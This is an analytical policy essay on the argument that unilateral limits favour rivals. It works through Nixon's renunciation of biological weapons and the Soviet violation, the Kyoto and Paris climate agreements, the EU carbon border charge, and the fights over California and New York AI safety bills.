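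In February 1970 Nixon also ended the program on toxins, poisons that living things produce and that fall between biological and chemical weapons. The toxin stockpile included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001).

### What the review told Nixon

Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons in April 1969. The Vietnam War had brought public criticism of them, and Congress was investigating the deaths of sheep near an Army test site in Utah. Nixon complained in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) that nobody had carried out such a review in over 15 years.

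The intelligence agencies had submitted their estimate of the Soviet program that February. Mauroni (2014) reprinted it with the other main documents in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*. The agencies wrote that almost everything they had seen earlier could have been public health work or defense, but that "recent evidence points to the development of BW [biological warfare] weapons". They could find no satisfactory explanation other than weapons for Soviet work on aerosolizing botulinum toxin. But they couldn't estimate which agents the Soviets had, or how much. They thought it highly unlikely that Moscow would open a strategic attack with biological weapons, though some evidence suggested that front commanders might receive them if Warsaw Pact armies were retreating.

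Nixon's advisers did not assume that the Soviet Union would hold back. In October the National Security Council staff called the threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable". They added that virtually any industrial nation could produce the agents, and that the United States would probably be unable to identify who was behind a clandestine attack.

The staff set out four options: keep a full arsenal, keep only incapacitating agents, research both offense and defense, or research defense alone. Every agency preferred only defensive research, except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

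### The case for keeping the weapons

At a meeting on November 18, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Nixon why they objected. He wanted to keep the existing stockpile and the ability to make more. He said the weapons were valuable mainly as a deterrent, and the American program was the only one in the free world. It cost just $7 million a year. The production plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start up in 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two to three years. He also said that it was hard to verify what the enemy had, and that it would be a catastrophe if the United States could not respond.

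Two of the argument's premises were well supported. Closing Pine Bluff would have slowed the United States, and nobody in the room had grounds to think that the Soviets would slow down too. Wheeler's version was also modest, since he asked for an inexpensive precaution and did not claim that the Soviets were ahead or that the United States needed to win a biological arms race.

The weak point in Wheeler's argument was its premise that relative position matters. The staff had found that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility", and if that was right, it made little difference how many the Soviets had. Wheeler didn't press the argument very hard. Later in the meeting he said the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and would like a minimal program "pointed to defense". This was close to the option everyone else already supported.

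### Why the objection failed

The judgment about military use rested more on timing and control than on killing power. The staff acknowledged that a small amount of agent could infect hundreds of square miles. But nobody could reliably predict the effects or confine them to a target area, and victims would take days to fall ill. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, told the meeting that an attack might take two weeks to incubate and that retaliation would take another two. A reply in kind would arrive about a month after the attack. DuBridge also admitted that the whole issue was scientifically unclear, so the judgment was reasonable but not an established fact.

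Incapacitating agents looked no better. Their only clear use was a first strike against an unprepared enemy that could not escalate, and the staff thought keeping them would do serious political harm.

Nuclear weapons provided the deterrent that Wheeler wanted from the biological stockpile. Kissinger, the national security adviser, made this argument to Nixon in a briefing memorandum the day before the meeting. Wheeler replied that a nuclear response risked nuclear escalation. This is probably his best point, since a threat to start a nuclear war over an outbreak of disease may not be believable. Mauroni, a former Army chemical officer who directed an Air Force center on unconventional weapons, has similarly argued that chemical and biological weapons offered "a buffer" between conventional and nuclear war. But Nixon was keeping the chemical part of that buffer. Chemical weapons act quickly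 enough to be useful, and DuBridge said he would rather respond with them than with nuclear weapons.

Another reason to give up the weapons was that they were cheap. A country with a large nuclear arsenal has little to gain from developing a weapon of mass killing that much poorer countries can copy. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, made this case and sent Kissinger studies on the high risk and limited utility of biological weapons. Here, concern for relative position supports the limit, because American work on germ weapons would narrow the gap between the United States and countries without nuclear weapons. This assumes that other countries would follow the American example or learn from American research, which is plausible but hard to demonstrate.

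The United States kept defensive research to compensate for giving up the weapons. Kissinger recommended keeping "only enough offensive research and development to protect against technological surprise", and the final order allowed studies of offensive agents needed to work out a defense. Laird proposed continuing with immunization. Keeping this research addressed the part of Wheeler's worry that the others shared, that the Soviets might discover something unexpected. It also left other governments with no easy way to tell American defensive work from preparation for offense.

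The decision also had political advantages. Laird told the meeting that opponents of biological weapons also attacked chemical weapons, which he considered necessary for deterrence, and he wanted the two separated. He considered biological weapons useless, and giving them up was partly a way to protect the chemical ones. Nixon liked the publicity. Wampler records that Nixon had Kissinger brief the White House staff the day after the announcement, to make the point that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved as much.

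### The same rival and the opposite decision

The decision on chemical weapons is the closest thing in this history to a controlled comparison. Officials made it on the same afternoon and faced the same unbound rival, but this time they accepted the argument for keeping the weapons.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on the Soviet Union | Signs of weapons development, no estimate of amounts | Estimated stockpile of 275,000 tons, possibly too high |
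| American stockpile | "Pounds, not tons", by Wheeler's account | About 30,000 tons |
| Speed of effect | Perhaps two weeks | Very rapid |
| Value in retaliation | Doubtful | Forces the attacker into masks and protective clothing |
| Nixon's decision | Give up the weapons, keep defensive research | Renounce first use, keep weapons for retaliation |

Wheeler must have left out weapons against crops when he spoke of "pounds", because the National Security Council staff put the yearly replacement of wheat rust alone at 16 tons. The chemical arsenal was still far larger than the biological one.

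The comparison with chemical weapons is imperfect, because they looked more useful and the evidence of a Soviet lead in them was also much stronger. The written reasons suggest that firm proof of a huge Soviet germ arsenal would not have changed Nixon's mind, though this isn't certain. The staff objected to retaliating with disease because of the delay, the unpredictability and the overlap with nuclear weapons, and those objections would apply however large the Soviet arsenal was.

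The setting also made the argument easier to defeat. Fifteen people attended the meeting, which lasted less than two hours, and only Wheeler spoke for keeping the stockpile. Nixon expected the Armed Services Committee to oppose him, but he didn't need its vote. He said in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that he had just met with congressional leaders, but he had made his decisions by the time he met them. The argument therefore lost among officials who had read a long review of the weapons, and nobody tested it on voters or on legislators who had heard only that the Soviets were arming.

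### A treaty without inspectors

In August 1969, Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. The draft provided for investigating complaints under the United Nations, but not for inspections on the ground. Nixon's advisers disliked this. Kissinger reported that nobody wanted to accept the draft as it stood, and some feared that supporting it would weaken American opposition to unverifiable terms in other negotiations. Philip Farley of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told the meeting that an inspection scheme was difficult to devise. Nixon endorsed the draft's principles and left the details for later.

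The Soviet Union wanted chemical weapons in the same treaty. Its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had discussed the Soviet proposal with Secretary of State William Rogers that fall, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. In 1971 the Soviet Union accepted a separate ban on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification, but it created no body to carry out inspections. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

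The United States gave up very little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention, because it had already renounced the weapons, and any Soviet compliance would be a gain. The main risk was that Washington would come to believe a Soviet promise it had no means of checking. The Senate approved the convention unanimously in December 1974.

### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union broke the convention on an enormous scale. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organization that hid much of the weapons work. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later estimated that the whole program employed about 60,000 people at its height. He also said that a single plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tons of anthrax in ten months of wartime production. The American stock that Nixon ordered destroyed had included just over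 200 pounds of anthrax. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a capacity and the second an inventory, but the Soviet program was far larger by any measure.

The program came to light slowly. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American specialists argued for years over whether to believe them. The size of the program became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, seventeen years after the convention was signed. Alibek left for the United States in 1992, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program that same year.

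One explanation for Moscow's cheating is that the Soviets assumed the American program had merely gone secret, a claim for which Mauroni cites Alibek. They had some grounds for suspicion. The Central Intelligence Agency had kept 100 grams of anthrax and small amounts of other agents in violation of Nixon's order, as Senate investigators revealed in 1975. Wampler suggests such revelations were probably an important motive for the Soviet program. But Biopreparat already existed by 1975, so the revelations can't explain why the program began, although they may have helped its defenders later. Officials who want to continue a program also have a reason to say the other side is doing the same.

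### What the cheating cost the United States

The Soviet Union is not known to have used these weapons against the United States or its allies. There is also little sign that it gained political leverage from them, which would have been difficult with weapons it denied having. The people known to have died from them were Soviet citizens. The convention's credibility suffered, and Russia inherited laboratories, pathogens and trained specialists that worried other governments long after the Cold War.

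It is harder to say whether keeping the American weapons would have helped. The Soviets were apparently developing theirs while the United States still had a program, so the American stockpile had not deterred them from that. It might have deterred them from using the weapons, but so might nuclear weapons, and we can't tell from the outcome which mattered. The absence of attacks is also weak evidence that the United States was safe. In a European war, Soviet commanders could have had agents that American planners didn't know about and had no vaccines against. Much of what is known comes from defectors, and foreign inspectors never gained full access to the Russian military laboratories, so there is little evidence of how the Soviet leadership meant to use the weapons.

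The Soviet violation does discredit reliance on an unverified promise. Anyone who took the Soviet signature as evidence that the program had stopped was badly wrong, and opponents of later agreements have had good reason to cite the case. This criticism applies less to Nixon's original decision, because he made it without any Soviet promise and assumed that the Soviets might well be building the weapons.

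The United States could take that position only because it had something else to deter the Soviet Union with. People who think a technology is decisive can't give it up on the same grounds. For someone who expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate even nuclear powers, there is no substitute, and a secret program like the Soviet one would be a disaster rather than an expensive violation. Allowing defensive research would also be a much less comfortable compromise if studying the technology meant building it.

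The United States took far longer to give up chemical weapons, which the same advisers did consider useful. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan persuaded Congress to restart production. His successor, George H. W. Bush, canceled the program in anticipation of a global treaty. That treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, also bound Russia and provided for inspections.

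## Climate agreements: Kyoto exempted China, Paris included it

Climate policy allows a comparison that the Cold War cases don't, because the rival's status changed while the issue stayed the same. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set no limit on Chinese emissions, but under the Paris Agreement of 2015 China made its own pledge. If the competitive-disadvantage argument depended on China being exempt, it should have lost most of its force under Paris.

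Both agreements grew out of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, which set voluntary goals that most countries, including the United States, failed to meet. In Berlin in 1995, the members decided to negotiate stronger commitments for industrialized countries. This "Berlin Mandate" exempted developing countries, including China, from any new commitments.

### The Byrd–Hagel resolution

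On July 25, 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for *S. Res. 98*, a resolution by Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. It set two conditions for signing any agreement at Kyoto or later. An agreement that required new cuts from industrialized countries also had to require "new specific scheduled commitments" from developing countries within the same compliance period. The agreement also could not seriously harm the American economy.

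The second condition did not depend on other countries, so a treaty that bound China as tightly as the United States could still fail it. The Senate was therefore not offering to accept limits in exchange for Chinese ones. The resolution was advisory, but President Bill Clinton could hardly expect two-thirds of the Senate to vote for a treaty that failed either condition.

Its sponsors gave different reasons for it. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), Hagel said that scientists had not established that there was a problem. Byrd thought that human activity was probably warming the planet and wanted immediate action. He objected that exempt countries would "siphon off American industries" while their own emissions grew. He expected China's coal consumption to rise by 111 percent between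 1995 and 2015, compared with 22 percent for the United States. He was willing to let poorer countries begin with modest commitments, as long as they were binding.

Wendell Ford, a Democrat from coal-mining Kentucky, called the proposed treaty "a massive foreign aid package paid for with American jobs" and put the loss at up to 600,000 jobs a year. Hagel cited a labor federation's estimate of 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs in total, and he entered into the Record an article with a figure of 250,000. The administration had just abandoned its attempt to estimate the losses, so senators had no official figure to compare with these.

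The exemption also supported the argument in a way that has no close parallel in arms control, because it affected whether a limit would do more good than harm, as well as who would slow down. A missile treaty still limits the American arsenal if the Soviet Union cheats. But if a carbon limit drives a steel mill from Ohio to China, the emissions move with it, and the limit eliminates jobs without helping the climate. Economists call this carbon leakage. Hagel quoted a draft study for the Department of Energy on six heavy industries, which found that the main effect of limits would be to "redistribute output, employment, and emissions" to countries outside the agreement.

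Hagel correctly predicted that China would become the largest emitter, but he expected this by 2015, and China passed the United States in carbon dioxide emissions in about 2006. The prediction about jobs is harder to judge because the United States never adopted the limits. American manufacturers still lost many jobs to Chinese competition in the following decade, so other cost differences evidently mattered a good deal.

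John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, voted for the resolution but warned that among its cosponsors "there are some who do not want any treaty". Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, more or less confirmed this minutes later by describing the resolution as a stand against any binding UN greenhouse treaty. Hagel and Kerry also disagreed about emissions trading, which lets a country or company that finds cuts expensive pay another to make them instead. Kerry argued that trading would lower American costs and give developing countries a reason to accept limits. Hagel said he opposed it in any form. Trading should have appealed to someone worried only about cost and China's exemption, so Hagel probably had other objections. He did mention national sovereignty and inspections by a UN bureaucracy.

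The senators therefore agreed less than their unanimous vote suggests. Byrd demanded Chinese limits to get a better treaty, while Roberts demanded them to prevent any treaty.

### Kyoto without China

China was not going to meet the first condition in 1997. According to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Kyoto Daily Bulletin #2* (1997), a campaign group's report from the conference, Chinese delegates told Hagel privately that they would join no treaty requiring further commitments from them. They had a serious argument that the industrialized countries had caused most of the problem. Byrd acknowledged this argument but dismissed it. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for industrialized countries only, including an American target of 7 percent below 1990 levels.

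Opponents could by then cite the Senate's vote. "This body is on record by a vote of 95–0," a senator said later that year in a speech printed in the Congressional Record. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush wrote to Hagel and three other senators with two objections to Kyoto, which matched the two Byrd–Hagel conditions in the same order: it "exempts 80 percent of the world", including China and India, and it would seriously harm the American economy.

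### What Paris binds

The negotiators of the Paris Agreement dropped the exemption for developing countries, including China, that had kept the United States from ratifying Kyoto. Every member sets its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution.

The Paris Agreement's binding obligations are mostly procedural. Each country must submit a pledge, renew it every five years, take domestic measures aimed at achieving it, and report its emissions and progress for experts to review. A country has no legal duty to achieve its pledge. A committee oversees compliance, but the agreement requires it to be "non-punitive". Industrialized countries must also provide finance to poorer ones, though the agreement doesn't set an amount for any country.

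The Americans insisted on the voluntary targets. A late draft stated that developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide reduction targets. Kerry, by then Secretary of State, had the word changed to "should", because a binding target would probably have had to go to the Senate. President Barack Obama then joined the agreement on his own authority. The change in wording arguably also avoided the first Byrd–Hagel condition, which applies only to agreements that mandate cuts.

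| | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| American target | 7 percent below 1990 by 2008–2012 | 26 to 28 percent below 2005 by 2025 |
| Chinese target | None | Carbon dioxide to peak around 2030; emissions per unit of output 60 to 65 percent below 2005 by 2030 |
| Force of the targets | Binding on industrialized countries | Not binding on anyone |
| Duty to report and submit to review | Stricter for industrialized countries | Both, with some flexibility for developing countries |

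The Paris Agreement bound both China and the United States to its procedures, but not to any particular amount of emissions cuts. China was no longer exempt from any important duty that applied to the United States, except providing finance.

The pledges were far from equal. The United States pledged an absolute cut in emissions, while China pledged to cut emissions per unit of output, which allows emissions to rise if the economy grows fast enough. A country that quadruples its output while cutting this ratio by 60 percent emits 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 times as much as before. In 2025 China announced its first absolute target, a cut of 7 to 10 percent from its peak by 2035, but the target did not limit how high the peak could be.

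### From "exempt" to "easier terms"

Opponents had adapted the argument even before Paris. In November 2014 Obama and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, announced their targets together, partly to answer the complaint that China was doing nothing. Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader and a cosponsor of Byrd–Hagel, replied that the deal required the Chinese "to do nothing at all for 16 years", counting the years until China's emissions were due to peak in 2030. Others repeated the old objections. During the Paris talks, The Daily Signal's *Why Paris Climate Conference Is a Throwback to 1997 Kyoto Debate* reprinted quotations from Hagel's 1997 speech and found that many of the concerns "still hold true today".

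President Donald Trump announced on June 1, 2017 that the United States would withdraw from the Paris Agreement. He said China could increase its emissions for 13 years and "do whatever they want". He also said the agreement let China build hundreds of coal plants but not the United States. The coal claim was wrong, since the agreement neither permits nor forbids coal plants. But he had a point about the pledges, because China's allowed its emissions to grow for years while the American pledge required cuts.

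In the same speech Trump called the agreement "non-binding" and complained of the "draconian" burdens it imposed. These claims are difficult to reconcile, though he could have argued that a pledge creates political pressure or that American courts might give it weight. But if the problem was that Obama's pledge was too high, Trump could probably have submitted a lower one and stayed in. Instead he offered to renegotiate on terms fair to the United States. The countries whose agreement he needed declined, and they had little to offer him because each country had largely written its own terms.

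Joe Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021, and Trump withdrew again on January 20, 2025. In his executive order, Trump required that environmental agreements not "unduly or unfairly burden the United States", and he objected to sending American money to countries that did not need or deserve it. The order didn't mention China, but in his speech that day he said that the United States would not sabotage its own industries "while China pollutes with impunity". This sounds like the complaint of 1997, but under the Paris Agreement neither China nor the United States would face a penalty for missing its target.

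Including China in the Paris Agreement meant opponents could no longer say it was exempt, but they could still argue that the agreement favored China. They could point to another difference between the two countries, and there will always be one while their economies are at such different stages. The later complaint wasn't necessarily dishonest, because an agreement can include a rival and still treat it leniently. Byrd would probably have found China's pledge too weak, since he had asked for binding commitments. But he had also said that limits should depend on a country's level of development, which is roughly what Trump was objecting to.

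The argument's success also depended on whose approval was needed. It succeeded in 1997, when supporters of Kyoto needed 67 Senate votes to ratify it, and failed in 2015, when Obama could join Paris without a Senate vote. It succeeded again whenever a president who believed it took office.

### What voters do when other countries fail

Politicians who make the argument assume that the public will resent paying for limits that others ignore. Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer tested this in *Commitment Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* (2019), using survey experiments with 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States. They randomly assigned respondents different information about whether other countries were failing to reduce their emissions, then asked for their views of the agreement. A difference in support between the groups could therefore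 be attributed to the information.

News of other countries' failures did not noticeably reduce support in either country. This is some evidence against the idea that people support a limit only on condition that other countries do their part. The samples were big enough to detect a large drop, but perhaps not one of a point or two.

One plausible reason for the result is that many people support or oppose climate action because of their views on the climate, their own costs or their party, and news about foreign emissions changes none of these. Others may have already expected the failures. The design of Paris may also help, because people whose country chose its own target are less likely to feel cheated when another country misses a different one.

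None of this means that the argument can't work on voters. A survey respondent reads a short neutral text and pays nothing. A voter in a campaign hears that a particular factory will close and that China will get the jobs. The experiment is good evidence that a rival's failure doesn't undermine support by itself, and much weaker evidence about what happens when a politician uses that failure to attack a costly policy. (Polls on AI and China raise the same difficulty.)

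### Free riders or domestic losers

*Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), by Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger, found that governments adopted climate policies whatever other countries were doing, and with or without a treaty to restrain free riders. The paper reviewed policy data, archives and interviews with officials. It found little support for the usual account, in which every country benefits from emissions cuts made anywhere, so each would prefer that others make them, and none acts without assurance that the rest will.

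One view is that the main conflict over climate policy is inside each country, over who pays. Coal companies and their workers lose from a carbon limit, while makers of wind turbines gain, and policy depends on which side is stronger. On this view, senators from Kentucky would have opposed Kyoto even if China had accepted all its terms, and China's exemption gave them an argument that also appealed to people with no stake in coal.

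What happened after the American withdrawals fits this fairly well. Europe and Japan still ratified Kyoto after Bush rejected it in 2001, and no other country followed Trump out of Paris in 2017. But staying in Paris requires very little of a government, so the second example is weaker evidence than it seems.

Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto in 2011 is harder to interpret, because either theory explains it. The environment minister, Peter Kent, made almost exactly the free-rider complaint when he explained that a treaty that did not cover the United States and China could not work. But Canada was also far above its target, had a growing oil sands industry, and faced a large bill for foreign credits if it stayed. Aklin and Mildenberger accept that the two theories often predict the same behavior, so many of the cases are not strong evidence for their own view either.

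Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, disputed the logic of the test. Aklin and Mildenberger had read the free-rider theory as predicting that countries would match each other's efforts, and that they would do nothing without a formal agreement. Kennard and Schnakenberg denied that the theory predicts either.

Free riding can prevent most worthwhile emissions cuts even when no country's choice depends on what the others do. If there are ten identical countries, each ton cut anywhere might be worth $1 to every one of them. In each country, the first ton costs 10 cents to cut, the second 20 cents, and so on. A country acting alone cuts 10 tons, whatever the others do, because the eleventh would cost it $1.10 and bring it only $1. But the eleventh ton would be worth $10 to the ten countries together, and if they acted as one, each would cut 100 tons. Every country cuts something without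 a treaty and none reciprocates, yet free riding prevents nine tenths of the worthwhile cuts. In the prisoner's dilemma, too, the best choice does not depend on the rival's.

This reply weakens the evidence against free riding without providing much evidence for it. A third position combines the two. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, starts from the costs that climate action imposes on fossil fuel producers, who either pass them on to consumers or lobby to block the policy. When producers block it in many countries at once, global cooperation fails. This seems about right for Byrd–Hagel, since Ford was defending Kentucky's miners and Byrd wanted a global bargain, yet both voted for the same sentence about developing countries.

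If domestic losers drive the opposition, binding the rival will not satisfy them. They will want protection or money.

### Charging at the border

A border carbon charge gives domestic producers some protection. The home country puts a price on its own emissions and charges importers the same price for the emissions from making their goods. A foreign steelmaker can then no longer undercut a domestic one in the home market merely because its own government has no carbon price. A country can impose the charge without the rival's agreement, as it can with controls on chip exports.

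The first large scheme is the European Union's carbon border adjustment mechanism. Heavy industry in the EU must hold an allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide it emits. Governments used to give out many allowances for free to keep factories from moving abroad, which protected jobs but weakened the incentive to cut emissions. The border charge is meant to gradually replace the free allowances.

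The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) has applied since January 1, 2026 to imports of iron and steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers will pay by buying certificates, at a price tied to auctions in the EU's own carbon market. EUROMETAL's *European Commission announces Q2 2026 CBAM certificate price* gives €75.36 per metric ton of emissions for the first quarter of 2026 and €75.28 for the second. Importers have not paid anything yet, because sales of certificates for 2026 imports begin on February 1, 2027, according to Silva (2026), in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*. They must hand in the certificates by September 30 of that year. Importers who hand in too few owe a penalty of €100 per ton, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

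EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component* sets out the formula. Suppose that making a ton of imported steel released 2 tons of carbon dioxide, and that a comparable European plant still gets free allowances for 1.4 tons. The importer pays for the other 0.6 tons, about €45 at the first-quarter price. With no free allowances left, the bill would be about €151. Any carbon price already paid abroad is deducted, so if the foreign producer had paid €15 at home, the €45 would fall to €30.

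That deduction gives the rival's government a reason to adopt its own carbon price, since it can then collect money that would otherwise go to Europe. The European Commission issued detailed rules for the deduction in November 2026, and they explicitly include Turkey's emissions trading system (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*).

The first version of the levy raised the price of steel in Europe but not the price of imported goods made from steel, so a European manufacturer of metal parts could lose business to a foreign one. On December 1, 2026 EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the levy to 417 such products from 2028. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) reports that this would raise the value of the imports covered from €111 billion to €265 billion a year.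 Both institutions still have to adopt the deal formally. According to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026), the deal also allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances", which importers will no doubt request.

Other countries can still retaliate against a charge they never agreed to. In November, Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) described the danger of a dispute with India at that month's UN climate conference. The charge also doesn't help a European steelmaker exporting to Brazil, where it competes with producers who pay no carbon price.

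European industry is still asking for relief. In July 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the carbon market, and in September Peter Liese, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the file, published his own draft. Neder (2026) objects in *EU ETS amendments*, a position paper from the campaign group Sandbag, that both would give industry more free allowances and weaken the system. Liese justified his draft by saying that companies need the money to cut their emissions. That complaint about cost would remain even if every foreign competitor paid the same carbon price.

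## State AI laws and the attempts in Congress to override them

American technology companies objected to the cost of regulation long before they mentioned China. Mark Zuckerberg prominently linked the two in April 2018, when he testified to the Senate after a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him what kind of regulation would not help. In the answer quoted in VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems*, Zuckerberg accepted that companies should get special consent for face recognition, but he argued against stricter limits by warning about Chinese competitors.

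Others who cited China in those years mostly wanted money. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The defense contractors Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they asked for a larger Pentagon budget for AI. Anthropic has cited China to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which designs the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. People who agree that America must beat China can still disagree about policy.

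Transformer's choice of examples may not be neutral, because it is critical of the race idea and its main funder also financed research groups that shaped the chip controls, but the quotations are clear enough. In January 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, gave a pure example of the complaint about unilateral constraints. Trump had just revoked an order by President Biden that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Sacks said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

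### The groups that paid to spread the argument

By 2025, well-funded political groups were making the argument. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television ads about an AI race with China. Its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". In August 2025, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates). It raised over $100 million, in part to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta also started two super PACs, one to influence AI policy in California and one to support state candidates who agree with the company.

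Leading the Future soon targeted Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The group's leaders said such state laws would "open the door for China to win", according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. But the RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to any sufficiently large model that was developed, deployed or operating in New York. A Chinese company selling such a model there would have had the same duties as an American one.

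The spending is good evidence of what experienced campaigners think will persuade people, but much weaker evidence of what did.

### California's SB 1047

The first big fight over a state law had come a year earlier. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill on frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). The version in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. It required developers, before training such a model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan that included testing. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. From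 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year.

Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and many industry associations opposed SB 1047 and predicted that it would undermine Californian and American competitiveness. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website on which it claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. In a more careful letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up", so this was the worst time to impose "unproven and arbitrary burdens" on the industry.

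OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that "a clear federal framework" would help the United States keep its advantage over countries like China. This argument is about which government should make the rules, and it is compatible with strict rules. OpenAI also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reports that Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company offering its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters.

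Whether SB 1047 could have helped China depends largely on whether Wiener was right about this. Andreessen Horowitz said he was wrong. It pointed out that the bill's text didn't require a developer to have any connection with California, and argued that American law does not let a state regulate conduct outside its borders, so developers could escape by moving away. But a developer that escaped by moving to Texas would still be in the United States, so only California would lose it. A state law gives China an advantage only if it burdens developers across America while leaving Chinese ones alone. If SB 1047 covered everyone who served Californians, a company in Beijing that did so would have had the same duties as one in Austin.

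The bill's definition of a developer excluded governments but not foreign developers, so it covered Chinese developers selling in California. In practice, the bill would have bound mostly American companies, for two reasons.

SB 1047 would have exempted some Chinese models because of their size. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model three months after the fight over the bill ended. A standard estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters the model uses at each step (37 billion for V3) times the number of word fragments it trains on (14.8 trillion). This gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations for V3, a thirtieth of the bill's threshold. An American model of that size would also have been exempt. The bill treated the largest models more strictly, and those happened to be American.

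The other reason is enforcement. An American company can hardly give up the California market, while a Chinese one can do without it and still sell at home. California would also have struggled to collect a penalty from a company with no American assets, or to stop people from downloading a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were already public. Opponents had a fair point about enforcement, though a narrower one than the website's.

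Both chambers of the legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. His message didn't mention China. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings. He worried about curtailing innovation, but he also said that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", the opposite of what OpenAI had told him. The companies got the result they wanted, and he may have had private reasons for the veto, but his stated objections don't depend on competition with China.

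### The successor bill and the companies that would not obey

Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise the state, and in 2025 Wiener returned with SB 53, which dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. It required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. In a press release, the California State Senate said the bill would write into law what companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to do. If that was accurate, the bill would have slowed them very little.

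In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom, Lehane (2025) argued that companies operating in China are "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit from rules that burdened their American competitors "with inconsistent standards". This addresses the objection that SB 53 would cover Chinese companies too, because it treats them as bound but likely to cheat, as critics of SALT II had treated the Soviet Union. Lehane offered no evidence for the prediction, though it is plausible for a company with no staff or property in America.

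Lehane's claim about the burden was harder to defend. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign a European code of practice, and he wrote that the code's requirements were similar to many that California was considering. He asked the state to treat companies that signed the code as compliant with its own law. This would sensibly avoid duplicate paperwork, but if California's law added little to what OpenAI was already doing, a Chinese competitor could gain little by ignoring it.

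Newsom signed SB 53 that September. The table compares the tests in the main bills.

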